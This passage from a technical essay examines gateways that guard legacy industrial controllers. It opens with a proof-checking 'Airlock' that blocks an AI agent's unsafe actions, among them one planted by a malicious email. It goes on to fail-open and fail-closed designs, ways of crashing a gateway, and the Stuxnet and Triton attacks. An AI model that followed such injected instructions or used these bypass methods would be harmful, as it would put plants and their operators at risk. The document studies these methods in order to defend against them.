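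In one illustration, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating. The statement it would have to prove is false, so no proof can pass the check and the booking doesn't happen. The same thing happens when a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

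A request names the tool and its input, the snapshot of the situation that the proof relies on, how many control steps may pass before the proof expires, and the proof. The Airlock forms the statement itself, as Necula and Lee's operating system does. Leaving out the allowance for delay, the statement has two halves:

$$\exists s'\; D(i,s,s') \;\;\wedge\;\; \forall s'\,\big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)$$

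$D(i,s,s')$ means that, according to the tool's model, an action with input $i$ that starts in state $s$ can lead to state $s'$. $C$ is the contract. The right half requires every possible result to respect the contract, including the states that occur during the action. The agent must prove both halves for every starting state that respects the contract and is consistent with what the agent observes.

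The left half requires the model to allow at least one result. A gate for the tank would need this check too. If the model's author didn't consider levels above 3.0 m, the model might give no results for a tank that starts at 3.1 m. "Every possible result is safe" would then be true because there are no results, and a gate that checked only the right half would open the valve on an overfull tank.

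Ciliberto and colleagues see the main advantage of proofs over ordinary rules as the policy writer having to anticipate less. It is easy to state that a car must not crash, but very hard to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. With proofs, the policy writer states what must stay true and how the tools behave, and the agent has to justify whatever it wants to do. With such a justification, a sender could fill the tank for 40 seconds with the drain open, even if no one had written a rule for that case.

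The drawback of requiring proofs is that someone has to find them. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that safety through specification runs into basic limits, and reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. This is less of a problem for the gate, because it only checks proofs, and solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check once someone supplies them. If the sender can't find a proof, the gate rejects the command. Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantees in Lean, but leave measuring how often agents find the proofs in time to future work.

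Their guarantees rest on assumptions, and a legacy plant would struggle with several of them:

- **The record matches the world.** For the tank, this depends on the level sensor.
- **The contract expresses what people want.** Ciliberto and colleagues' example is a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.
- **The agent can't act except through the Airlock.** This is Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the guard.

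The model has to include any other ways an agent can act. If those actions could break the contract during any request, the agent can't prove any request safe. For example, many valves have a handwheel. If the model allows somebody to turn it at any moment, the agent can't prove that any opening is safe, but a proof that leaves out the handwheel doesn't apply to a valve that has one. The owner would have to lock the wheel and add the lock to the list of things to trust.

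Papers in this field use "proof" in different senses. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses it for structured evidence such as approval receipts and recorded assumptions. This evidence helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't establish that an action is safe. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) is closer to a proof gate because it translates financial rules into Lean and checks each action before it runs.

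### Can anyone prove things about a physical machine?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for such ideas. It has three parts: a world model that predicts what an action would do, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the action against both. For the tank, the formula is the world model, the 3.0 m limit is the safety specification, and the gate is the verifier.

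Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal faults. This did not show that the landing would succeed, or even that every transistor worked. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave most of it.

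Dickson adds that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for instance, would require simulating a human body for years, and in 2022 the leading simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Nobody could measure the starting conditions for simulating a human body either. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, as it since has, but to help much less with models and specifications.

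In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's individual points but drew a different conclusion. On DNA, Omohundro argued that nobody needs to calculate whether a sequence is harmful. A biosafety board could sign the sequences it considers acceptable, and the synthesiser would refuse anything unsigned. The proof would only have to show that the machine makes only signed sequences. This plan is much more modest than the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, but also far more practical. The paper has AI systems refusing to produce designs unless they are provably safe for humans, so Dickson's reading of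 it was fair.

A chemical plant could adopt this approach fairly directly. Many plants make their products in batches by following fixed recipes: fill for 20 seconds, heat, stir, drain. Process engineers could test and sign each recipe, and the gateway would pass only the signed sequences. The gateway would not need a physical model of the process, but it would still need a level sensor, because filling for 20 seconds is safe only if the tank is low enough at the start. An attacker who hijacked an operator's screen could also still run a permitted recipe at a bad time, such as when the storage tank downstream is full.

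Dickson and others doubt that anyone can verify arbitrary complex systems. Omohundro also replies that designers can build new systems so that verification is possible. This part of the reply helps legacy equipment less, because a 20-year-old PLC was not designed that way. Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems remain open to attack.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection about models more directly. A model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee, as long as its errors are all on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the same reason, the description of the starting conditions doesn't have to be complete. Ammann also recommends giving guarantees over short periods, switching to a safe mode if nobody has verified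 the next period in time, and monitoring the real system for departures from the model.

Dickson allows that verification might give guarantees "about rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time", which is roughly what the owner wants for an inlet valve. The tank formula is an approximation of this kind. It assumes the largest inflow, the slowest valve and no drain, and it only has to hold for 25 seconds. The dispute is about which hazards can be modeled this way. Levels, speeds, and pairs of valves that must not open together mostly can, because a few measurable numbers bound them. A runaway chemical reaction or a fatigue crack in a pipe usually can't, and a gate that requires proofs will either ignore such hazards or refuse nearly every command.

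Dickson's last objection is a practical one, that the physical machine may not match the one described in the proof. Its transistors and wiring might differ from the drawings, and Dickson concludes that owners would need intensive, continuing physical inspections. Omohundro's main answer is hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering. That protects the gate, but it would not detect a maintenance crew fitting a larger pump at the tank. To keep the proof consistent with the equipment, somebody has to time how fast the tank fills after every such job and update the number in the gate's rule.

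## Time limits, and what happens when a gateway fails

A gateway at a tank can take a second to check an "open" command without anyone noticing, but a second is far too long for a message that tells a breaker to cut off a short circuit. Before putting a gateway on a working control line, the owner has to find out how late each kind of message may arrive and choose what the line will do when the gateway fails.

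### How late a message may be

The strictest published limits are for electrical substations. IEC 61850, the standard for communication inside them, sorts messages into classes by how quickly they must arrive. Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Validating Ethernet Networks for Mission-Critical Protection, Automation, and Control Applications*, list the main ones:

| Message | Time limit |
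|---|---|
| Trips (signals that open a breaker during a fault) and blocking signals | 3 ms |
| Releases and status changes | 10 ms |
| Fast automatic interactions | 20 ms |
| Slow automatic interactions | 100 ms |
| Operator commands | 500 ms |
| Events and alarms | 1,000 ms |

These times include processing in the sending and receiving devices as well as network transit, so a gateway can use only the time that remains.

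The 3-millisecond limit also has to hold almost every time. Chelluri and colleagues combine IEC 61850 with an older standard for protection signals, and conclude that 99.9999 per cent of trip messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds and the rest within 18. A gateway that usually takes half a millisecond but stalls for 20 milliseconds once in 10,000 messages would fail, despite its low average delay.

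Motion control can have even shorter time limits. In a printing press or a robot arm, several motors must stay synchronized, so the controller sends each motor's drive a new speed or position on a fixed cycle, often a millisecond or less. PROFINET, a widely used industrial Ethernet protocol, reserves part of each cycle for these messages. If a gateway delays a message by a fraction of a millisecond, the message can miss that reserved time, leaving the drive to work from old data.

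Ordinary process polling can tolerate much longer delays. An electricity-industry standard that Tsang and Smith cite allows up to 0.2 seconds for the reply to a poll, and a gas company that polls a site once a minute could accept far more.

### The cost of holding a message

On a slow serial line, most of the delay comes from waiting for the message to arrive. The command that sets the pump's speed takes twelve bytes on Ethernet and eight in the serial version of Modbus: the unit, the function, the register, the value and a two-byte checksum. With its start, parity and stop bits, each byte takes up 11 bits on the wire. At 9,600 bits per second, this command and the longest Modbus frame, 256 bytes, take:

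$$\frac{8 \times 11}{9600} = 9.2\ \text{ms} \qquad\qquad \frac{256 \times 11}{9600} = 293\ \text{ms}$$

A gateway that holds each whole frame before forwarding it adds the frame's transmission time again, for both the request and the reply. A poll with an 8-byte request and a 256-byte reply therefore takes 302 milliseconds longer, and a control centre that polls ten PLCs in turn through one such gateway needs about three extra seconds per round.

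YASIR avoided most of this wait by releasing the message early and corrupting its last byte if the tag was wrong. A command filter could in principle do the same with even less delay, because a Modbus write command ends with its checksum. After six of the eight bytes, the filter has the function, register and value, and it can corrupt the checksum if the command breaks a rule. The delay would be about one byte, or 1.1 milliseconds. Both methods work only if the PLC discards damaged frames.

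Over Ethernet at 100 megabits per second, the pump command and all its addressing arrive in about 6 microseconds, so nearly all the added delay comes from the gateway's own processing.

### What filters add in practice

Zvabva, Zavarsky and Butakov (2018), in *On the Challenges of Achieving IEC 62443 Security Requirements in Time*, tested the use of firewalls to divide a plant network into zones, which the IEC 62443 industrial security standards encourage. They put three Linux firewalls in a row between a Modbus client and server, with rules that read the contents of each message. With one rule on each firewall, requests took an extra 0.57 milliseconds on average and 4.8 at worst. With 18 rules on each, the average delay rose to 1.7 milliseconds and the worst to 19.2.

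The average delays would be short enough for almost any operator's command. The worst case would exceed the 18-millisecond limit for trips, and it came from a run of only 1,000 messages, which is too few to test a requirement of one in a million. But the client sent a message every 0.1 milliseconds, far more often than a real operator's screen would, so some of the delay was probably queueing. The results are also a little erratic, since the average with 18 simpler rules that read only addresses was 3.3 milliseconds, longer than with the rules that read Modbus.

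Zvabva and colleagues recommend keeping firewalls of this kind on links where timing isn't critical. They summarise earlier tests of commercial products, in which firewalls from Moxa and Belden took about twice as long as one from Fortinet that couldn't inspect Modbus. Most manufacturers don't publish such figures, according to *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of an Industrial Application-Layer Firewall*.

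Purpose-built checks can be fast enough for a substation. Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of checking GOOSE messages, which can carry trip signals, on a laboratory substation at Virginia Tech in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*. One verified an authentication tag, one looked for impossible jumps in the message numbering, and one did both. All three had processing delays within the time limit for GOOSE messages. The combined check was worth the extra time because the tag check alone accepted replayed messages.

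Designers still leave such checks out. In *An Adaptive Overcurrent Protection for Solar-based DC Microgrids Using IEC 61850* (2023), a GOOSE message takes 0.066 milliseconds without security and up to 1.8 milliseconds with it, and the designers chose the faster option. That looks like a poor choice if the real limit is 3 milliseconds, since the secured message would still meet it, though it could use more than half the time allowed.

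Running the check inside the PLC also adds delay, and a legacy device couldn't run the software anyway. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) reports that detection software inside a PLC added about 2 milliseconds to the median Modbus response.

Monitoring traffic without interfering with it adds the least delay. Many network switches can copy all their traffic to a spare port, where a separate computer inspects the copy. Byrne, Abukhousa and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks*, compared a laboratory power-monitoring network with and without such a monitor, using 32,927 timed exchanges while the monitor was running. The timing differed by less than 0.12 milliseconds. If the monitor crashes, the plant keeps running as before. But the monitor can only raise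 an alarm, and by then the PLC has already received the command.

### Doing the slow work in advance or in hardware

A gateway can also meet a tight deadline by doing the slow part of the check before the message arrives. The simplest example is the Trusted Safety Verifier, which checks each new control program once, taking minutes, and adds no delay to later scans and commands.

The gateway can't check individual commands in advance, because they depend on the state of the plant, but it can approve a range of them. Suppose a controller sends the pump's drive a new speed every millisecond. The gateway could run one slow check to confirm that any speed between 1,200 and 1,500 rpm is safe for the next ten minutes as long as the inlet valve stays open. It would then only have to compare each of the 600,000 commands that follow with two numbers. The approval has to lapse as soon as the valve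 closes, so the gateway also needs a fast, trustworthy signal from the valve.

For switching commands on a power grid, the gateway could keep a list of lines that are currently safe to open. Lin and colleagues needed 200 milliseconds per check on their largest grid. At that speed, checking 100 lines one at a time would take 20 seconds, so the list would be recent enough for most purposes. But 100 lines make 4,950 pairs, which would take over 16 minutes to check. The load on the grid may change in that time, so the gateway could precheck only the most important pairs.

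The remaining option is to run the check in hardware. Doran, Schneider and colleagues, in *Towards Securing Hard Real Time Networked Embedded Devices and Systems*, built a packet filter for PROFINET on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The filter can start checking a message's first bytes while the rest is still arriving. It is also designed to run alongside decryption, so that either unit can discard the message and stop the other.

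No measured delays are given, but the design allows an estimate. A filter program has at most 256 instructions, each taking one to five clock cycles. These programs can't loop, so the longest possible run is 1,280 cycles, or about 13 microseconds at an assumed 100 MHz. A fixed upper limit is more useful than a low average when only one message in a million is allowed to be late.

The filter keeps nothing in memory between messages, so it could enforce the pump's 1,500 rpm limit but not a limit on how fast the speed changes. Doran and colleagues are adding a small memory that other circuits can write to. This would help the filter block, for example, a PROFINET message that resets the network settings of every device. Devices need that message's protocol during start-up, so the filter would accept the protocol until a status bit shows that start-up is over, then block it. The researchers intend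 the filter for new devices, but the design would also allow a gateway to use the same chip.

### Bypass relays and heartbeats

The owner of a fast enough gateway still has to plan for its failure. Many industrial gateways contain a bypass relay, a small switch between the two network ports. While the gateway is working, an electric current holds the relay off, so traffic has to go through the inspection software. When the power fails, a spring joins the two ports and traffic passes through uninspected. This design is called fail-open. The name can mislead, because electricians call a switch "closed" when current can flow through it, and the relay in a fail-open gateway closes when the power fails.

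A power cut releases the relay, but a software crash usually doesn't, because the power stays on. Designers therefore add a heartbeat, a signal that the software sends to the relay's control circuit at regular intervals. If the signal stops, the circuit releases the relay. But if a separate program sends the heartbeat, it can continue after the inspection software hangs. The relay then stays as it is, and the gateway blocks or mishandles traffic indefinitely. The Modbus translators that Balduzzi and colleagues tested failed in roughly this way, staying powered on but no longer translating.

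Cisco's *Configure automatic hardware bypass for power failure (ISA 3000)* warns that the ISA 3000, an industrial firewall, performs no firewall functions during a bypass. The changeover also breaks connections. The firewall normally rewrites the numbers that keep each network connection in order, so after a bypass a device that expects the rewritten numbers receives the original ones and drops the connection. Cisco recommends turning the rewriting off beforehand, but some connections will still have to restart.

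Another Cisco firewall switches to bypass in more situations. Cisco's *Configure Secure Firewall 3100 FDM 7.7.0 Hardware Bypass* lists them as a crash or restart of the application, a crash, restart or upgrade of the whole device, a loss of power, and a manual command. A separate setting lets the owner choose whether traffic passes unchecked or stops when the inspection software is down or busy.

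Some gateways can't fail open. If the receiving box of a YASIR pair turned into a plain cable, the PLC would get encrypted bytes and throw them away. If the sending box did, the receiving box would find no valid tag. A translator between Ethernet and serial lines has the same limitation, since the two sides use different protocols. A bypass relay is useful only in a gateway that passes on messages in a form the legacy device can read.

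### Why plants want gateways to fail open

TXOne Networks' *Security That Cannot Become the Outage*, a security company's sales page, argues that "An OT security appliance that fails closed is an outage." It says plant owners have mostly refused to put security devices in the path of their traffic and have bought products that only detect attacks. The company's answer is a relay that works independently of the inspection software, so a software fault can't block it.

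The number of failures supports the owners' caution. Manufacturers state reliability as a mean time between failures. Suppose a company installs 1,000 gateways with a mean of 200,000 hours each. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of failures is:

$$\frac{1000 \times 8760}{200\,000} \approx 44\ \text{per year}$$

One of the company's gateways would fail about every eight days. If each failure cuts off a site and the technician takes a day to arrive, some site would be out of contact for about 44 days of the year. TXOne Networks gives a mean time between failures of 700,000 hours for its own products, which would reduce this to between 12 and 13 failures a year.

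Outages can come from maintenance as well as hardware faults. *ICCP Communication Failure Due to Firewall Patch Update* (2016), from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes how a scheduled firewall patch cut a control centre's links to other organisations for more than 30 minutes. Mean time between failures normally leaves out events like this, although owners have to patch gateways often.

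For many plants, then, a fail-open gateway is the only kind that operations staff will accept. Random failures also give an attacker little to exploit. With a mean time between failures of 200,000 hours, each gateway fails about once in 23 years, so an intruder would probably wait many years for the one at a particular pumping station to fail.

### A reason to crash the gateway

Failing open is riskier if an attacker can cause the failure, because anyone who can crash the software or cut the power gets an unfiltered connection to the PLC without having to defeat any of the gateway's rules.

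Industrial inspection software sometimes has faults that would allow this. NVD's *CVE-2022-20685*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, describes one in Snort, a widely used inspection engine that Cisco develops. The fault was in the code that reads Modbus traffic, the part of Snort that protects old industrial equipment. An attacker could send malformed Modbus traffic, without logging in, and make the engine hang and stop inspecting. Cisco has since fixed the fault.

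The result of an attack would have depended on how the owner had set the firewall. If it passed traffic while the engine was down, commands would have reached the PLC unchecked. If it stopped traffic, the attacker would have cut the operators off from the plant. Proofs that a parser never crashes, like those Claude produced for open-source libraries, are therefore especially valuable for fail-open gateways. The option to pass traffic when the engine is busy is riskier, because an attacker may only have to send more messages than the engine can handle, and a proof about crashes doesn't prevent that.

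A restart also leaves a gap. NetScaler's *Ethernet Bypass*, which describes an office network product, explains that the relay stays closed until the restarted appliance is fully ready. According to the trade magazine Mission Critical, a Moxa firewall for legacy industrial devices takes 30 seconds to start. That is quick for a firewall but much longer than the 9 milliseconds that the serial command to the pump takes.

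In 2019, attackers used a flaw in the web interface of a US utility's firewalls to restart them repeatedly for about 10 hours, according to Dark Reading's *US Power Grid Cyberattack Due to Unpatched Firewall*. The utility had not installed the update that fixed the flaw. Each restart interrupted communication for no more than five minutes, either between the control centre and its generating sites or between equipment at those sites, and nobody lost power. The firewalls were at the edge of the network, and traffic stopped when they did. If they had been fail-open filters, the operators would have noticed less and the sites would have been exposed at every restart.

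An owner can reduce the incentive without giving up the relay. For example, the gateway could sound an alarm at the control centre whenever the relay closes, or allow only one automatic bypass a day and stop traffic if it fails again that day. Either measure costs little, but the second requires a control circuit that still works when the main software has crashed.

### The price of failing closed

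A fail-closed gateway stops all traffic when it breaks, which keeps attackers out but may also cut operators off from the plant. If the gateway at the tank fails just after passing an "open" command, the PLC still has that request in memory, and the operator's "close" command can't reach it. The operator probably can't see the tank level either, since the reading usually travels over the same cable. The valve stays open until the PLC's program closes it, the safety instrumented system intervenes, or somebody turns the handwheel.

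Emergencies and gateway failures also tend to happen together. A flood, a lightning strike or a power cut can damage the gateway and the pump at the same time, just when an operator most needs to send a command.

The harm done when a gateway fails closed, blocking all traffic, depends on what it guards. Failing closed is the obvious choice for a program verifier, since the PLC keeps running its old program and engineers can usually wait a day to load a new one. For a filter on the operator's link, the owner has to compare the harm from a lost command with the harm from a forged one. The forged command is probably worse at a reservoir that can run unattended for a day, but the lost command is probably worse at a reactor whose operators may have to start emergency cooling by hand.

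A gate on the wire to the actuator has a better option when it fails, because it can put the machinery into a safe position. Many valves have a spring that shuts them when the signal disappears. If the gate on a tank's inlet valve loses power, the signal stops and the valve closes, so the tank can't overfill. *Evaluation of Time-Critical Communications for IEC 61850-Substation Network Architecture* (2015) notes that the substation standard also recommends fail-safe design to avoid undesired control actions. A spring works only if the valve has a single safe position. For a cooling valve that position is open, but some valves are dangerous both open and closed at certain stages of a batch.

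An emergency stop button on its own wire can also make failing closed more acceptable. The wire bypasses the gateway, which Anderson's conditions would normally rule out. But if the button can only stop the machine, and stopping is safe, an attacker who reaches the wire can do little more than cause an expensive interruption.

### Two gateways instead of one

With a second gateway in parallel, the owner can use gateways that fail closed and still keep the line working when one breaks. In a company with two gateways at each of 1,000 sites, about 88 gateways fail each year. If replacing one takes a day, the chance that its partner fails during that day is 24 hours in 200,000, or about 1 in 8,300. On paper, the company would lose both gateways at some site about once in 95 years.

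This assumes that the two gateways fail independently, but software failures often aren't independent. NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded* (2018) describes a security patch with an error that made a firewall stop handling traffic after running for 213.5 days. The switch to a backup did not work properly, and a utility had persistent trouble communicating with its remote sites. (A 64-bit counter of picoseconds overflows after 213.5 days, which may be where the limit came from.) If staff patch and restart both gateways of a pair on the same afternoon, an error like this will stop them together seven months later. Restarting them a few weeks apart would prevent them from stopping at the same time.

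In the 2019 attack, sites with paired firewalls stayed in contact because the second firewall carried the traffic while the first restarted, according to NERC's account as quoted by SecureWorld. The attackers may not have tried to restart both at once. Two identical firewalls have identical flaws, so a pair protects much less well against a determined attacker than against a worn-out power supply. Gateways from different manufacturers would be safer, but someone would have to write and maintain every rule twice.

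A backup that takes over only after a failure leaves a gap while the network changes over to it. Chelluri and colleagues call this gap "network darkness" and point out that someone has to measure it. Even a ring of ten switches has 900 combinations of endpoints and single failures. According to their analysis, 285 of these interrupt the path, and an engineer who doesn't know which ones has to test all 900.

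The Parallel Redundancy Protocol avoids the gap by sending every message over two separate networks at once, and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first. Herath and colleagues suggest it against an attacker who discards messages, because their checks cannot recover a missing message. With a gateway on each network, however, a command reaches the device if either gateway passes it, so an intruder needs to compromise only one.

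If a gateway fails while enforcing a rule that depends on past changes, its partner needs a record of those changes. For example, if the pump's speed may change by at most 100 rpm per minute, the partner needs to know the last minute's changes. Otherwise, an attacker could change the speed twice as fast by forcing a switch between gateways halfway through the minute.

Most legacy PLCs also have a single port, so a device in front of it has to join the two paths. That device has no backup, but it can be much simpler than a gateway. On Cisco's 3100 firewalls, the owner can't use both kinds of protection together, because the bypass relay doesn't work when the firewalls run as a redundant pair.

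A central server like vBump makes redundancy more important. If a substation had two hundred separate boxes, each failing once every 200,000 hours on average, one would fail about every six weeks and affect a single device. One server with the same reliability would fail only once in 23 years on average, but it would cut off all two hundred devices together, including the ones that isolate a fault on the line.

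### Letting people switch the gateway off

Staff sometimes need to bypass a gateway that is working correctly. During a fault, an engineer may have to load a corrected program into the PLC at once, but the Trusted Safety Verifier's check takes several minutes. McLaughlin and colleagues propose a bypass switch, which they compare to the emergency stop button on heavy machinery. The switch is similar in its location and ease of reach, but its effect is closer to the opposite because it removes a protection.

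It matters a lot whether the bypass is physical. On the ISA 3000, an administrator can turn the bypass on by sending the firewall a new configuration, but must send another to turn it off and remove each from the firewall's settings immediately afterwards. Cisco acknowledges that this takes "frequent and careful editing". An intruder with the administrator's password could turn the bypass on from anywhere, and an engineer could forget to turn it off.

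Waterfall Security's *Secure Remote Access for OT* describes a better arrangement for sites behind a one-way link. Someone at the site physically switches on two-way communication, for example so that a vendor can diagnose a fault remotely. A built-in timer then cuts the connection and restores the one-way link. An attacker on the network can't switch on two-way communication, but could use it while it lasts.

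Process plants face the same problem with safety instrumented systems, because technicians must sometimes disable part of one to test or repair a sensor. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, allows the plant to keep running in that state only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures make up for the lost protection. It also requires a limit on how long the bypass may last. Plants usually require a signed permit, keep an alarm or warning light on throughout, and have an operator watch the reading, ready to shut the process down by hand.

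An owner could apply these rules to a gateway with few changes. At the tank, the shift leader would sign for a 30-minute bypass, and somebody would stand by the level gauge until it ended. The permits would also be a useful record of how often staff bypass the gateway. If they do so every week because it keeps refusing legitimate commands, the gateway's rules need fixing. An attacker could also be provoking the refusals, since staff who lose patience with a gateway will bypass it themselves.

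The method is hardest to use at an unstaffed pumping station an hour's drive away. No one is there to turn the switch or watch the gauge, and in an emergency an hour may be too long to wait. The owner will be tempted to let the control centre turn on the bypass remotely, but an attacker who took over the control centre could also turn it on.

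## Attacks from behind the gateway: Stuxnet and Triton

An attacker doesn't need to bypass a gateway if the harmful instructions come from a computer the gateway trusts or from the controller behind it. Both happened in the two best-documented attacks on industrial controllers. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, targeted uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Triton reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017.

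### Stuxnet's two attacks

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin rotor. Too much pressure or speed can break the rotor. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that Stuxnet contained two attacks, one using pressure and the other using speed.

Both attacks started from an engineering station. In Stuxnet's case, this was a Windows computer running Step 7, the software engineers use to program Siemens PLCs. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the malware spread over local networks and on removable drives until it found such a computer. It carried stolen digital certificates so that its drivers looked legitimate to Windows. The infected computer then changed the code on the PLC and hid the change from any engineer who looked for it. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that an earlier version spread only through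 infected Step 7 project files.

The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges at Natanz. The plant ran them in groups of 164, called cascades, and had a protection system to cope with constant breakdowns. Valves cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate, and an exhaust valve at each stage of the cascade released excess gas. Stuxnet's code sat between the PLC's normal program and its electrical inputs and outputs. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and to the normal program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything. The malicious code then closed the valves through which gas left the cascade. Langner thinks it kept the exhaust valves shut by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors. The code monitored the centrifuges and stopped before a catastrophe, which suggests that the attackers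 wanted rotors to fail early without revealing why.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a much simpler method, changing the speed of the rotors, which normally spin at 63,000 rpm. Stuxnet raised the speed to 84,600 rpm for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the whole cascade to 120 rpm and brought it back up, which took 50 minutes. Each time a rotor passes through certain critical speeds, it vibrates and can break.

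Langner found that only Stuxnet's pressure attack replayed recorded readings, although many accounts say the speed attack did. The speed attack suspended the PLC's normal program, which stopped updating the speeds in the PLC's memory, so any screen that read them would have shown the last normal values.

It isn't clear how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* considers Stuxnet a possible cause of an unusually large number of centrifuge failures. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers were infected.

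### What gateways would have seen at Natanz

These analyses don't test any gateway against Stuxnet, so the verdicts here are inferences from how the malware worked.

| Gateway | What it would have seen | Would it have stopped Stuxnet? |
|---|---|---|
| Link authenticator | Correctly tagged traffic from authorised machines | No |
| Command filter on the operator's link | No harmful commands, perhaps some odd requests for data | No, but it might have raised an alarm |
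| Program verifier | The altered program on its way to the PLC | Probably the speed attack, possibly the pressure attack |
| Filter between PLC and machinery | Abnormal speeds, or an abnormal pattern of closed valves | Probably the overspeed, the rest only with more elaborate rules |

An authenticator beside the engineering station tags whatever that computer sends, including the malware's uploads, just as it would tag commands from a hijacked operator's screen. YASIR's counter wouldn't have caught the replayed readings coming back from the PLC either, because the PLC itself repeated them in new messages with fresh counts.

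A command filter on the operator's link would have had no harmful command to refuse, because Stuxnet's sabotage ran inside the PLC. But every five seconds, infected monitoring computers requested data from the PLCs outside the areas that the normal program uses. Langner says anyone who had studied this traffic would have become suspicious within hours, though he isn't sure that Natanz used the monitoring software in question. A filter with a list of the memory areas each screen may read would have refused these requests and could have sounded an alarm.

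A program verifier such as McLaughlin and colleagues' TSV had the best chance of stopping Stuxnet before it did any harm. Stuxnet could hide its code from engineers at the infected computer, but a verifier reads the program as it travels over the cable to the controller. A rule that no drive may exceed 65,000 rpm would have rejected the overspeed, provided the check covered enough scans to reach it. Stuxnet waited a month between runs, which is a problem for a bounded search but not for a method like k-induction that covers every scan.

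The pressure attack would have been harder to catch because its code was about ten times as complex, so the check might not have finished, and because someone would have had to write a rule linking the outflow valves to the gas feed. A verifier that rejects any program it can't finish checking would still have blocked it, but only if the program passed through the verifier. Langner notes that engineers can configure many controllers only by plugging a laptop into a local serial port, which bypasses a verifier on the plant network.

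### The last gate before the rotor

A filter between the PLC and the drives could have ignored the program altogether. The drives at Natanz were frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its power supply. Symantec found that Stuxnet looked for drives running between 807 and 1,210 Hz and then ordered 1,410 Hz, 2 Hz and 1,064 Hz. Multiplying by 60 gives the speed in rpm:

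$$1410 \times 60 = 84\,600 \qquad 2 \times 60 = 120 \qquad 1064 \times 60 = 63\,840$$

The first two match Langner's figures, and the third is close to normal. A range rule of 807 to 1,210 Hz would have blocked the first two and allowed the third, which does no harm by itself. The lower limit would need an exception, because engineers sometimes have to stop a centrifuge. The owner might require a person at the machine to approve each stop of a whole cascade. The filter would also need several copies, since each PLC reached its 164 drives over six separate fieldbus segments.

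Some modern drives have a built-in speed limit called "safely-limited speed", which the owner can protect with a password. It serves the same purpose without an extra box, but most legacy drives don't have it.

A filter on the valves would have had more trouble with the pressure attack, because centrifuges at Natanz failed so often that each closure looked routine. A state rule could forbid closing every outflow valve while the feed is open. A rule based on pressure would need its own gauge, because Stuxnet had also corrupted the plant's pressure readings. Langner thinks the staff could have detected the speed attack without instruments, by taking off their ear protection and listening to 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

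### Triton and the safety controller

Attackers used Triton at the petrochemical plant in June 2017 and again in August, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Triton targeted a Schneider Electric Triconex safety controller, which would shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government blames a Russian state research institute for the attack.

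*Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, says the intruders used valid passwords, remote-access machines and badly configured firewalls to get into the plant's control network. From there they took over the engineering computer for the safety system. A physical key switch on the controller determines whether it accepts new programs, and *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, found that somebody had left the switch in program mode during normal operation.

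The malware then sent the controller a program over the vendor's own programming protocol, which requires no authentication, according to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial security team. The program looked ordinary but changed the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory. The attackers could then read and alter the controller's memory over the network and run their own code.

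None of this was catastrophic by itself, because a safety controller doesn't run the process. But ICS-CERT warns that an attacker could disable the protection and push the process out of its safe limits at the same time. Dragos' *TRISIS Takeaways* argues that the attackers probably wanted more than a shutdown, since they could have caused one without installing anything in the firmware.

The Triton attackers shut the plant down by mistake. A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares the results. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that investigators found the controllers shut the plant down when a check on the code in the redundant processors failed. The FBI attributes this to bugs in the malware. The plant was down for more than a week, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The attackers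 later broke into a file server there to find out how the plant had responded.

The group also targeted a second facility. According to Tripwire, they spent almost a year in its corporate network before they reached the safety system's engineering computer.

### What gateways could have done about Triton

The four positions look different in front of a safety controller. Again these are inferences, as nobody has published a test.

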